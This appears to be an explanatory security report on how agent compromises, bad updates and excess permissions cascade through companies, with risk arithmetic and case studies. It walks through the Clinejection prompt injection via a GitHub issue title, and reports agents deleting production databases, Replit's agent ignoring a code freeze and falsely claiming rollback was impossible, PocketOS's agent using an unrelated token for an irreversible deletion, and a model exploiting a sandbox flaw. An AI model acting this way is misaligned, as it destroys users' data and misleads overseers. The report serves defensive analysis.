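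An AI agent had put Cline's publishing credentials at risk. In December 2025, Cline set up an agent running on Anthropic's Claude to sort the issues that people reported on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could submit text to it, and it could run shell commands. The security researcher Adnan Khan explains in *Clinejection* (2026) how an attacker could have used it to reach the release system:

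1. The attacker opens an issue with an instruction planted in the title, and the agent runs the attacker's code.
2. The agent has no permission to change Cline's source code. But its job shares a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that publishes a test version every night. The attacker's code replaces some of those files.
3. The nightly job loads the replaced files, which copy its publishing credentials.

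In Khan's tests on a copy of the repository, the agent ran the planted code every time. The credentials for nightly releases could also publish official ones, because the software registries tied each token to a publisher or a package and didn't distinguish between nightly and official releases.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January and got no useful reply, so he published it on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token. npm's management page for the organisation then showed no active tokens, because it didn't list the exposed one. Cline now tests the old credential itself to confirm that it has stopped working.

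Nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief got the token. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with Cline's cache around the start of February, and considers the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in, though not a certain one. Cline's account describes the flaw but doesn't establish that the thief used it. The case is good evidence that an agent with broad permissions can endanger a release channel, but weaker evidence that an attacker got in through such an agent.

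### Why the average hides the danger

If the earlier 0.2% monthly risk for each of the company's 1,000 laptops covers bad updates as well as attacks, the company loses two laptops a month on average, whether they fail separately or all at once. But the standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from the average, is very different in the two cases.

For n laptops that fail independently with probability p, the standard deviation is √(np(1 − p)), or 1.4 here. If one fault always takes down every laptop together, it is n√(p(1 − p)), or 45. The company could also divide its laptops into ten groups of 100, each with its own management service, so that a fault in one service takes down only that group:

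| How laptops fail | Average lost per month | Standard deviation | Chance of losing any in a month | Chance of losing all in a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 2 | 1.4 | 86% | practically zero |
| In ten separate groups | 2 | 14 | 2.0% | practically zero |
| All together | 2 | 45 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

If the laptops failed independently, the company would lose ten or more only about once in 22,000 months. If they all failed together, it would lose all 1,000 about once in 500 months, yet still have a 79% chance of getting through ten years with no failures. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that the arrangement is safe.

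Even a weak correlation between laptop failures can make the number of failures much more variable. If each of n laptops fails with probability p, and the correlation between any two failures is ρ, where 0 means independent and 1 means always together, the standard deviation of the number of failures is √(np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)). A correlation of only 0.01 raises it from 1.4 to 4.7.

### When is central management worth the risk?

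Holding the 0.2% fixed understates the benefit of central management, which exists largely to lower that figure. A central service can patch 1,000 laptops in a day and detect when ten of them start behaving strangely in the same way. It can also revoke stolen credentials in bulk, as GitHub eventually did after the Nx attack.

Suppose central management of 1,000 laptops halves each laptop's own monthly risk of loss, from 0.2% to 0.1%, but the management service has a probability q of failing each month and causing the loss of every laptop. The average loss is then about 1,000 × (0.001 + q) laptops a month. Central management lowers this average as long as q is below 0.1%, which means less than one total failure every 83 years on average. If q is 0.02%, the average falls from 2 laptops a month to 1.2, but the standard deviation rises from 1.4 to about 14.

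The average is a poor guide if losing everything at once is much worse than losing the same number of laptops over many years. A company can replace a single lost laptop with a spare from a cupboard. Suppose each laptop costs k times as much to lose in a total failure as it does to lose alone. With q at 0.02%, the average monthly cost under central management is about 1,000 × (0.001 + 0.0002k), where 1 is the cost of losing one laptop alone. Without central management, it is 2. Central management therefore has the lower average cost only if k is less than 5.

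For a software company that can send everyone home for two days, k might be fairly low. It could be far higher for a hospital whose staff need the computers to look up patients' medicines.

Even so, few companies would benefit from giving up central management. Unmanaged laptops still share an operating system and often the same AI model, so their failures wouldn't be independent, and their individual risk might be much more than twice as high. Keeping the management service and reducing either its chance of failure or the number of devices one failure can reach usually makes more sense.

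### Gateways that hold every agent's permissions

The same trade-off applies when a company gives its agents a central gateway, credential broker or shared tool server. In *KedgeFlow*, He and Yu (2026) propose a gateway that holds the credentials for a company's systems, so the agents don't need them. For each action, an agent has to present a signed, single-use permission for that exact action. This limits what an attacker can do with a compromised agent. But He and Yu say the protection fails if the attacker compromises the gateway, the people or programs that set its policy, or the component that issues permissions.

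An attacker who compromises the gateway gains all the permissions behind it. Suppose a company has 200 internal services and each agent can use five of them. An attacker who controls one laptop can reach five services through its agent, but one who controls the gateway can reach all 200.

Combining permissions can also defeat a safeguard that depends on separating them. If one agent is allowed to request payments and another to approve them, neither can pay a false invoice alone, but anyone who controls the gateway can both request and approve the payment.

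The probable theft of users' tokens from Context.ai's central store shows that this isn't only a theoretical problem.

A gateway can still lower the risk considerably. In the earlier example, ten of the 1,000 engineers kept cloud-administrator tokens on their laptops, and an attacker had a 21% chance of getting at least one within a year. If the company moves those tokens to a gateway that has a 0.1% monthly chance of compromise, the yearly chance of theft falls to 1.2%. An attacker on one of the ten laptops can still send requests through the gateway, so the benefit depends on the gateway refusing harmful ones. In the rare case where an attacker takes over the gateway, they also gain the other engineers' permissions.

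Many companies concentrate permissions without getting even this benefit. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys, while only 21.9% give agents their own identities. A shared key must carry every permission that any of its agents needs, so if all 1,000 laptops hold the same key, an attacker who takes over one laptop gets all of those permissions. A well-protected gateway is much safer, and several smaller gateways for different departments would limit the damage further, though the company would have more systems to maintain.

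### Approval by two administrators

Microsoft published advice for Intune customers within days of the Stryker attack. A week after the attack, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) urged organisations to follow it and said the principles also apply to other companies' device-management software. Both recommend giving administrators only the permissions their jobs require, using phishing-resistant login methods, and requiring a second administrator to approve the most sensitive changes.

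Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* explains how the last of these works. One administrator submits a change with a reason, and a different administrator from a chosen group approves or rejects it. If it is approved, the first administrator then completes the change. A company can require this for wiping devices, deploying scripts and applications, and changing security policies or administrators' roles. Global administrators need approval too, so a new global administrator account couldn't wipe a device by itself.

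CISA's *Enable Multiple Administrative Approval (MAA) for Access Policies* (2025) had listed this remedy as a countermeasure a year before the attack. Stryker hasn't said in its public updates whether it had turned it on.

Two-person approval helps most when the two accounts are hard to compromise together. If an attacker has a 2% chance of taking over each administrator's account in a year, and the two events are independent, the chance of getting both is 0.04%. But both administrators might receive the same phishing email or keep their passwords in the same place. If an attacker who has one account has a 25% chance of getting the other, the chance of getting both rises to 0.5%. The protection disappears if the attacker can add an account to the group of approvers, or if the second administrator approves requests without reading them.

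The feature also has practical drawbacks. Intune doesn't notify approvers when a request arrives, and requests expire after three days if nobody acts on them. Script approval covers only Windows devices. If a company requires approval for role changes before it has set up its approvers properly, it may need approval to fix the setup. Waiting for a colleague to approve an action is also a problem when a thief has an executive's laptop. Microsoft (2026) suggests an emergency route with a review afterwards, but that route needs strong protection because attackers can use it too.

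### Limits on commands and staged rollout

Microsoft also advises companies to restrict which devices each administrator can affect, for example to those in one region. In the invented company, assigning 100 laptops to each of ten administrators would come close to the ten separate groups in the table. These limits wouldn't restrict a global administrator, so Microsoft recommends granting such powerful roles only for a limited time and not using them for everyday work.

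Neither Microsoft's advice nor CISA's includes a cap on the number of devices that administrators can wipe in an hour. With a limit of 50 an hour, the attackers at Stryker could have wiped about 150 devices in three hours instead of the nearly 80,000 reported. The limit would have to apply to the whole company, and no administrator should be able to raise it alone.

Staged rollout applies a similar idea to updates. The company sends a change to a few devices, checks that they still work, and then sends it to a larger group. Microsoft does this for both code and configuration changes in its Azure cloud service, whereas CrowdStrike had not done it for configuration. CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed a computer the next time Windows sent Falcon a certain kind of routine notification, so even a brief test on a few customers' machines would probably have exposed it.

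Releasing a security update in stages leaves the remaining devices unprotected for longer. Suppose the company first sends an update to ten laptops and holds it back from the other 990. If one update in 1,000 is bad enough to disable every laptop that installs it, waiting saves an average of 990 × 0.001 = 0.99 laptops per update. If attackers compromise each unprotected laptop with a probability of 0.01% an hour, they compromise an average of 990 × 0.0001 = 0.099 laptops for each hour of waiting. Waiting is therefore worthwhile for up to ten hours, assuming any fault shows up in that time. During a fast-moving attack, the best wait might be only a few minutes.

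Customers can also delay updates themselves. A company that waited 24 hours before installing any new version of Cline would not have installed the tampered one, because Cline had withdrawn it by then. The company would need a way to install urgent security fixes sooner.

Staged rollouts work less well for changes to agents. A crashed laptop stops reporting to the management service, which is easy to notice, but an agent with a badly worded standing instruction keeps running and may look healthy. Someone therefore has to check what the first group of agents did before the company extends the change to the rest.

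### Separate devices and a way to recover

Microsoft recommends that administrators use dedicated, better-protected computers for their most powerful accounts. If an administrator reads email and manages 1,000 laptops on the same machine, anyone who compromises it could take over the management session. An AI agent on that machine adds another route, because an instruction planted in outside content could lead it to use a browser already logged in to the management service. The dedicated computer is therefore a bad place for an agent that reads such content.

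Petri's *Why Microsoft Intune Belongs in the Tier 0 Identity Control Plane* argues that device management needs the same protection as the systems that control identity, and that CISA's advice covers only part of the problem. The argument is convincing for any service that can run scripts on an identity administrator's computer, since whoever controls that service may also be able to control the administrator's account.

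A company also needs a way to recover when the management service is unavailable or under an attacker's control. Stryker had to regain access to its systems while removing the intruder. If every administrator's computer depends on the same service, one mass wipe could erase the machines the company needs for repairs. The company could avoid this by keeping a few computers outside the service, along with emergency accounts that it stores securely and tests periodically.

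Administrators had to recover from the CrowdStrike outage without their usual central tools for a different reason. CrowdStrike had withdrawn the faulty file, but computers that couldn't start properly couldn't reliably download the correction. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* reports that staff had to fix each computer by hand unless they could automate the work. SecurityWeek describes a tool Microsoft released the next day that let administrators make the repair from a USB drive, though they needed a working Windows computer to create the drive.

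If a repair takes 15 minutes, 1,000 laptops need 250 hours of work, or about three working days for ten technicians. Employees who work from home would have to bring in their laptops or follow instructions over the phone. Each laptop with an encrypted disk may also need its own recovery key, so a company that keeps its only copy of those keys in the failed service could be unable to repair those laptops.

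Microsoft has since introduced quick machine recovery, which lets it send fixes to PCs that can't start normally. It is on by default for Windows 11 Home, but companies decide whether to enable it on their own machines. The feature could save technicians a lot of time after another faulty update. It wouldn't restore files an attacker had erased, so a company still needs backups that nobody can delete through the management service.

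## How do wrong policies and excess permissions start a cascade?

A company can also lose its backups without an attacker or a faulty update. In February and April 2026, AI agents at two small organisations deleted live databases while working on other problems, and the backups the organisations relied on were lost too. Nobody had asked for either deletion, but the agents' permissions allowed it.

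### How an agent comes to hold too much

An agent that runs under its user's account starts with permissions for the user's whole job. If an engineer whose job includes releasing software asks an agent to correct spelling mistakes, that agent could also release software.

Tokens tend to be too broad because a token with too few permissions fails at once and has to be replaced, while excess permissions go unnoticed until a program misuses them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give the example of an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Sometimes the excess is there from the start, as with Cline's issue-sorting agent, which could run shell commands.

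Permissions also build up. Suppose an agent needs a new permission every two weeks, each for a job that lasts two weeks, and nobody removes the old ones. After a year it holds 26 permissions but needs only one. Removing the other 25 takes work and might break something, while leaving them usually causes no trouble. People loosen approval settings for similar reasons. Some programmers let an agent do more without asking because it saves time, as Nolan (2026) reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*.

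Each connected tool then adds credentials. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million identities belonging to programs, which found 144 such identities for every human one. Most of them probably have nothing to do with AI, but at that ratio the invented company, with one person per laptop, would have to keep track of 144,000.

### What should an agent be able to do?

A sensible rule is that an agent may take an action only if its user, the agent itself and the current task all permit it. If U is the set of actions the user may take, A is the set the company permits for this agent, and T is the set the task needs, then:

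permitted actions = U ∩ A ∩ T

In practice, the result often depends on which credentials the agent can find, since a token usually works for whoever holds it. If the agent can use credentials C₁ to Cₖ, it can do whatever any one of them permits:

possible actions = C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₖ

Suppose an engineer at the invented company asks an agent to fix a bug on the invoice page. The engineer's laptop holds their own logins and an old release key that a former colleague left in a settings file.

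| Permission | User | Agent | Task | Under the rule | In practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Permitted | Possible |
| Change code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Permitted | Possible |
| Read bug reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | Permitted | Possible |
| Reset the test database | Yes | Yes | No | Refused | Possible with the engineer's login |
| Send email as the engineer | Yes | No | No | Refused | Possible with the engineer's login |
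| Delete the production database | No | No | No | Refused | Possible with the old release key |

The rule permits three of the six actions, but the credentials on the laptop permit all six, including one the engineer shouldn't be able to take. Adding a credential can only expand what the agent can do, and adding a condition to the rule can only restrict it.

Otsuka and colleagues apply a similar principle to agents that pass work to other agents. Each handover should narrow the permitted actions, so that no later agent can do something the person at the start didn't authorise. They found that OAuth handles a single handover well, but no standard in use can verify a whole chain of them.

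T is the hardest part of the rule to write, because somebody has to work out in advance what a task needs. The bug on the invoice page might come from the test database, and the agent would then have to stop and ask. If that happens ten times a day, the engineer will probably want a wider list.

### How policies go wrong

A permission that was appropriate when the company granted it can be wrong by the time the agent uses it. In one of the agencies' hypothetical examples, an agent sorts customer-support tickets using another company's scheduling component. The agent checks permissions once, at start-up, and reuses the result. After an attacker takes over the component, the agent keeps relying on the stored approvals, so it can use account-management functions that should need a new check each time. Poor separation between agents then lets the attacker reach the agents that handle billing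 and refunds.

The same flaw can do harm without an attacker. If an engineer changes teams and the agent doesn't restart for three weeks, the agent keeps the old team's access that whole time.

The agencies warn that an incomplete or outdated allow list, which names what an agent may use, can give the agent access to commands and resources beyond what the company intended. This could happen if the list covers only some of the ways to perform an action. For example, a company might restrict what the agent can run in the shell but not what it can ask a tool server to do. An old list may also include a program that has since gained new functions.

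Settings can also contradict one another. Suppose the company's policy requires agents to ask before deleting anything, the engineer has turned off confirmation prompts for database work, and a file in the project's folder permits every command. An agent that follows the strictest setting will still ask, but one that follows the most specific setting won't, and anyone who can edit the project's file can then override the company's policy. Two vendors' agents might resolve the conflict differently on the same laptop, so an administrator can't predict their behaviour from the company's policy alone. A mistake in the company's policy itself can spread to every device through central management.

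Sharing credentials between test and production systems is particularly risky. Customers use the production system, while the test system is a place where people can break things safely. An engineer may therefore let an agent do almost anything in the test system. If the same credentials work in production, the agent can do almost anything there too.

### The procurement agent and the patching agent

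In the agencies' procurement scenario, one agent's excess permissions endanger the work of several others. A company uses an agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output.

An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool that the procurement agent uses and gains the agent's permissions. The attacker can change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert, because the logs show a trusted agent doing its usual work.

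Suppose the attacker changes a supplier's bank account number in a contract. A payment agent reads the contract and sends money to the new account. An accounting agent compares the payment with the contract and finds that they match. The company appears to have checked the payment twice, but both agents relied on the same altered contract. Phoning the supplier could have revealed the change.

In this scenario, the currency converter's risk depends on its function, on what the agent can do with its output, and on whether it can use the agent's credentials. A company that considered only the function would rate the converter as low-risk.

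The patching agent mentioned earlier deletes firewall logs at the request of a malicious insider. The company's system allows this because it checks only what the agent may do. The rule would block the deletion, both because the insider has no right to delete logs and because the patch doesn't require it.

Firewall logs record connections between machines, so deleting them could remove the evidence of a separate intrusion. If the insider has already copied files to an outside server, investigators might never find out. It is also hard to narrow a patching agent's access much, since patches change files in many places. Denying it access to the logs would be easier than listing every file it might need.

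### Amazon's Kiro

In mid-December 2025, a system used by customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, was down for 13 hours, according to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

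Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a role with the wrong permissions. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that by default Kiro asks before acting, but that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected".

The two sides' accounts conflict less than their argument suggests. Employees told the Financial Times that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineers hadn't needed the usual approval from a second person. In its reply, Amazon didn't dispute this and said it had since made such reviews mandatory for access to production. It didn't say what Kiro had done.

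If the newspaper's sources are right, the model erred in choosing to delete a system that customers were using. Deleting and rebuilding an environment is often a reasonable repair in a test system. The engineer's role and the missing review allowed that choice to cause an outage.

Amazon says the interruption did not spread to its computing, storage or database services and that no customers contacted it about the problem. By contrast, a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 took ChatGPT and other customers' services offline.

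AWS employees also told the Financial Times about an earlier disruption involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon told the newspaper that this was also user error and hadn't affected a customer-facing AWS service. Amazon later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the disruption was internal, but Amazon hasn't published enough detail to confirm this.

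### Replit's agent and the shared database

Replit is a service where people build software by describing it to an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using it to build an application when the agent deleted the production database. According to SaaStr, the database contained 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change a system, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. After its database queries returned nothing, the agent still ran commands that deleted the data. It then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, wouldn't work. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself.

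The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, so it didn't stop the agent. SaaStr says Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. The application also used a single database for development and live data, which Lemkin hadn't realised. The agent therefore had access to the live records during ordinary development work, without needing another credential.

The damage stayed within one application, and the data survived. But the loss could have become permanent if Lemkin had believed the false statement about recovery. Replit now gives each published application a production database separate from the one used for development.

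### PocketOS and a token for web addresses

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry, an agent deleted its production database. The agent was part of Cursor, a code editor, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what happened:

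1. The agent was working in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it came across a credential that didn't match.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
3. It searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web addresses.
4. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held production data. This took nine seconds.

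The agent chose an irreversible action that nobody had requested and used a credential meant for another purpose. It later said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. These errors led to the loss of production data because the token gave access to everything in the customer's Railway account, as Abdelwahab confirms on Railway's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

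Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane says Railway's tokens couldn't be limited to particular actions, environments or resources. Abdelwahab says Railway offered tokens for a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating them didn't make the right choice obvious.

Both may be partly right. The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab describes limit where a program can act, but apparently not what it can do there. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion. But if PocketOS needed to manage web addresses in production, a token limited to production might still have allowed a program to delete the database. Railway offered finer permissions through OAuth, but intended them for outside applications.

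The damage spread to PocketOS's customers. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, so rental firms had no record of recent bookings when people arrived for cars on Saturday morning. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer customers had no accounts in the restored database, but the payment system was still billing them.

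Crane wrote this account before Railway recovered the missing data. On 27 April Crane confirmed the recovery, which was apparently complete, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). The customers had still lost at least a day to emergency work.

### A missing file on a new laptop

The February incident began when Alexey Grigorev, who runs the DataTalks.Club course platform, changed computers. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database* on alexeyondata, he explains that he was using Claude Code to set up another website with Terraform. Terraform builds and removes cloud systems from a written description and records what it has built in a "state file".

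The state file was still on Grigorev's old computer. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing systems and started building new ones. Grigorev stopped it, told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and copied the state file across so the agent could compare them.

The agent replaced the current file with the old one, and Grigorev didn't notice. When deleting the duplicates individually stopped working, the agent proposed using Terraform to remove everything listed in the file. Grigorev thought this sounded sensible and let it continue. But the file now described the course platform, so Terraform deleted the platform's production systems, including a database with two and a half years of students' work.

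The model mistakenly treated the old list as if it covered only the duplicates. The deletion succeeded because the agent had permission to remove production systems as well as the new ones. Grigorev had put both projects in the same setup to save perhaps $5–10 a month, although the agent had advised keeping them separate.

The damage spread from one project to another and took the course platform offline for about a day. AWS restored the database from a copy that Grigorev couldn't see in his own account. The rule about user, agent and task would have helped only if it named individual systems, because the task required the agent to delete some things.

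### Who was to blame?

Amazon blamed user error for the Kiro outage, and Grigorev took responsibility for his own outage. Crane blamed Cursor for failing to enforce its safety rules and Railway for allowing the deletion without confirmation. The Daily WTF criticised the token's broad permissions and also criticised PocketOS for storing the token in its code.

These incidents needed both a bad choice and a permission that let it take effect, so looking for a single cause doesn't settle the dispute. Amazon argues that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. That is true when a role is too broad, but an agent could still make the outcome more likely.

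Suppose a person and an agent each attempt a wrong deletion once in 10,000 actions, and one role in 50 is broad enough for it to succeed. A person who takes 100 actions a day would then delete something important once every 5,000 days on average. An agent that takes 2,000 actions a day would do so once every 250 days. Amazon told the Financial Times it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Even with equal error rates, as in this example, the agent does 20 times as much damage per day because it takes 20 times as many actions.

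Halving the model's error rate would help as much as halving the share of roles that are too broad. A company can narrow its own roles, but it usually has to wait for somebody else to improve the model. The changes people made after these incidents reflect this:

| Incident | Explanation given | Changes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro | Amazon: a misconfigured role | Mandatory review by a second person for production access; staff training |
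| Replit | SaaStr: a shared database and an agent that ignored the freeze | Separate databases; a planning-only mode; better rollback |
| PocketOS | Crane: Cursor's and Railway's design | A 48-hour delay before Railway permanently deletes data |
| DataTalks.Club | Grigorev: too much reliance on the agent | Grigorev reviews and runs Terraform commands himself; separate backups |

None of these changes required a better model. This is only weak evidence that permissions and system design matter more than the model in practice, because a hosting company can change its deletion process within days but can't retrain another company's model.

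Crane and Lemkin both asked their agents to explain the deletions, and both received what looked like confessions. These are poor evidence of what went wrong, because a model writes such an explanation after the event and it can be plausible but wrong. Replit's agent had also given false information about recovery. A log of each request and the credential used for it is much more useful. Crane's broader point holds even without the confession. A rule in the model's instructions is advice, so the systems that receive the model's requests have to enforce the limit.

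### How a local error becomes a cascade

Automatic retries can prolong a fault that might have ended quickly. Suppose one agent passes a job to a second, the second passes it to a third, and the third sends a request to a database. Each agent tries up to three times. If the database is down, one job leads to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests, and 100 jobs lead to 2,700. Those extra requests could stop the database from recovering.

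The agencies describe a worse version, in which a small planning flaw causes agents to keep revising their plans and handing one another vague tasks until the system runs short of computing power. Some steps fail, and agents produce false results that others accept as true. One agent then selects a malicious or badly configured tool, which puts harmful instructions into the system and causes a security breach.

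An agent can also react to a failure by switching to a more powerful method, as Grigorev's did when deleting items one by one stopped working. Abdelwahab observes that a person who notices a mistake usually stops and asks for help, but an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse.

People can pass on an agent's errors too. Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in early 2026, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. One involved an AI tool. Amazon says an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool took from an outdated internal wiki, and that Amazon's systems let the error have a broader impact than they should have. Restricting what the tool could change wouldn't have prevented this, because the engineer acted on its advice.

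The extent of AI's role in Amazon's other incidents is disputed. According to Roytburg, an internal document listed changes made with generative AI as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone removed the reference before the meeting to discuss the document. Amazon says none of that week's incidents involved AI-written code.

Shared credentials make a faulty agent harder to stop. If ten agents and a nightly build use the same key, cancelling it also stops the nine working agents and the build. An administrator may hesitate to do that, and the faulty agent can keep working until the key is cancelled.

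Backups often determine whether an organisation loses a day's work or several years' data. Suppose an organisation has a 1% chance each year of losing its live data, and a 1% chance that its backup fails when needed. If the two failures are independent, the annual chance of losing both copies is 0.01%. If one permission allows deletion of both copies and every deletion removes both, the chance is 1%, or 100 times higher.

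PocketOS and DataTalks.Club were close to that second case. Each deletion also removed, or at least hid, the customer's usual backups. Both got their data back because the hosting companies could recover copies that the customers couldn't reach. An organisation that runs its own servers has no hosting company to do this, so it would need to keep a copy that its agents have no permission to delete.

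## What limits the spread, and what does it cost?

A backup that no agent can delete limits the damage after something has gone wrong. Other measures act earlier. They make the first compromise less likely, remove a step from the path between a device and core infrastructure, make stolen credentials less useful, or help defenders notice an intruder.

The choice between them matters a lot at the invented company with 1,000 laptops. An attacker who takes over a laptop there has a 3% chance of getting through the repository and the build system to the cloud account. Suppose the company narrows the build system's role, so that the chance of the last step falls from 0.2 to 0.02. If all the laptops share one configuration, the monthly chance of losing the cloud account falls from 2.6% to 0.26%, although no laptop is any safer. Making every laptop ten times safer instead achieves much less over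 a year:

| Change | One month, each compromise independent | One month, shared configuration | One year, shared configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| Monthly risk to each laptop cut from 0.2% to 0.02% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 2.7% |
| Chance of the last step cut from 0.2 to 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.26% | 0.3% |

A company that doesn't know which case it is in should therefore start with the last step, which also means fixing one role instead of 1,000 laptops. But narrowing that role protects only the cloud account, so an intruder who has reached the repository can still copy the source code.

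### Isolating the agent from the user's account

A company can separate an agent from its user's account to different degrees. A sandbox might let the agent open only the project's folder. A separate account on the same laptop gives the agent its own files and keys. A virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer, also isolates the agent from the laptop's other programs.

Bühler and colleagues tested isolation on a malicious tool server that tried to steal a login key. Without restrictions, the server read the key and sent it out. When the researchers blocked its network access, it could read the key but not send it. In a full sandbox, it couldn't read the key. Blocking the network is useful because a company may not know which files contain secrets, but it can often list the few addresses a program needs.

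In the Nx attack, a default setting sometimes confined Google's Gemini to the project folder, but the malware also took tokens without using an agent. Isolating an agent only helps against compromises that come through it.

An agent in a virtual machine still has to send code to the repository, so a planted instruction could lead it to send a harmful change. Sandboxes also have flaws, and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 exploited one in testing. A separate machine requires the user to set up tools and files in two places, and the agent can't help with anything that exists only on the laptop. It is probably worth the trouble for an agent that reads a lot of outside content.

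### Permissions for tool servers

AgentBound, a system by Bühler and colleagues, restricts tool servers much as Android restricts phone apps. Each server has a manifest that lists the kinds of access it needs. The user approves specific permissions, such as reading one folder or contacting one website. AgentBound then starts the server in a container with only those permissions.

Someone has to write the manifests, and the researchers used language models to do it, at a cost of $99.25 including a comparison with Android's own permission list. They sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers. Seventeen developers accepted theirs, four rejected them, four were still discussing them and 71 never replied. The reported accuracy of 80.9% is therefore based on 21 verdicts.

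The comparison with the researchers' handwritten lists is stronger evidence. Of the 29 entries that differed, 23 were permissions the model had left out. A missing permission stops part of a server from working until somebody adds it, which is annoying but safe. The other six gave a server more access than the researchers thought it needed.

The security tests used 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound blocked all nine attacks that tried to go beyond a server's permissions, for example by contacting an unlisted address. It did not block attacks involving the other five servers. One of these needed a database for its normal work, and an attacker could insert commands into its queries. The researchers wrote or checked the manifests by hand for these tests, so the results show what a correct manifest can block.

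AgentBound added less than a millisecond to each operation and up to about 0.4 seconds when a server started, delays too short to be a reason to avoid it. Maintaining the permissions is a larger burden, because a new version of a server may need new ones.

AgentBound restricts tool servers but not the commands an agent runs through its own shell. It also installs a server's package before the network rules take effect, so a malicious installation script could contact an attacker, though only from inside the container. An attacker who knew of a flaw in Docker, the software that runs the containers, could escape them.

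### A broker that holds the credentials

In KedgeFlow, the gateway that He and Yu propose for holding agents' credentials, a change goes through four steps:

1. The agent proposes an exact action, such as taking server A out of service.
2. A separate controller checks the proposal against the company's policy and issues a signed permission for that action only.
3. The agent presents the permission to the gateway, which checks that the request still matches it and marks the permission as used.
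4. The gateway obtains a credential for the target system and sends the request.

He and Yu tested whether a permission could be used twice by having 32 or 128 clients claim it at once. Across 6,560 attempts, exactly one client succeeded for each of the 82 permissions. In 12 other scenarios, the system refused forged approvals and requests whose target had changed after approval. When a response was lost, the gateway also refused to repeat a change that might already have happened.

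These tests used scripted requests, a single computer and a mock target system. They didn't include a language model, so they don't measure how often one would be fooled into proposing a harmful action. When He and Yu deliberately made the policy too permissive, a harmful action received a valid permission and went through.

Agents can also cause harm together even when each acts within its permissions. Suppose a service needs two of its three servers. One agent is allowed to take server A offline, and another is allowed to take server B offline. Each change is safe alone, but together they stop the service. KedgeFlow doesn't yet coordinate such changes.

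A broker also helps little if an agent can bypass it. He and Yu list the routes a company has to find and close: direct connections to the target, credentials in the shell, remote sessions, other agents and inherited tokens. Their test target refused three direct attempts, but a real company has many more routes to check. If stray tokens like the one PocketOS's agent found stay on the laptops, the company has added a new central point of failure without closing the old route. Finding all those tokens is probably harder than installing the broker.

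The broker can also interrupt work. If its record of permissions is unavailable, agents can't make any new changes through it.

### Separate administrator accounts

Many intruders reach core infrastructure by finding an administrator's credential on an ordinary computer. Schroder and Park (2025), in *Securing Sideways*, describe a way to prevent this in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing logins on a company's network. It sorts machines and accounts into three tiers:

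- Tier 0 contains the systems that control identity, and any machine used to manage them.
- Tier 1 contains shared servers, such as those that store files or run business applications.
- Tier 2 contains laptops, phones and other endpoints.

An administrator has a separate account, password and second login factor for each tier they work in. Active Directory blocks Tier 2 accounts from logging in to Tier 1 or Tier 0 machines. Ordinary employees can still open shared files, since that doesn't require logging in to the server's operating system.

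Schroder and Park describe an attacker who takes over a desktop through phishing, moves to a laptop and finds a workstation administrator's saved credential. On a network without tiers, the attacker uses this credential to enter a file server and eventually the domain controller, which checks everyone's login. With tiers, the credential works only on endpoints, so the attack stops there.

This conclusion rests on reasoning rather than an experiment. But the benefit could be large, because the saved credentials of logged-in users gave an intruder far more reach than local accounts did on the network Powell mapped.

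Tiers don't stop an attacker from moving between machines in the same tier. At the invented company, somebody with a workstation administrator's credential might still take over all 1,000 laptops. Active Directory also doesn't control GitHub tokens or roles in Amazon's cloud, which the UNC6426 attackers used, so a company would have to separate those permissions as well. It should also keep any agent that reads outside content away from Tier 0 and Tier 1 accounts.

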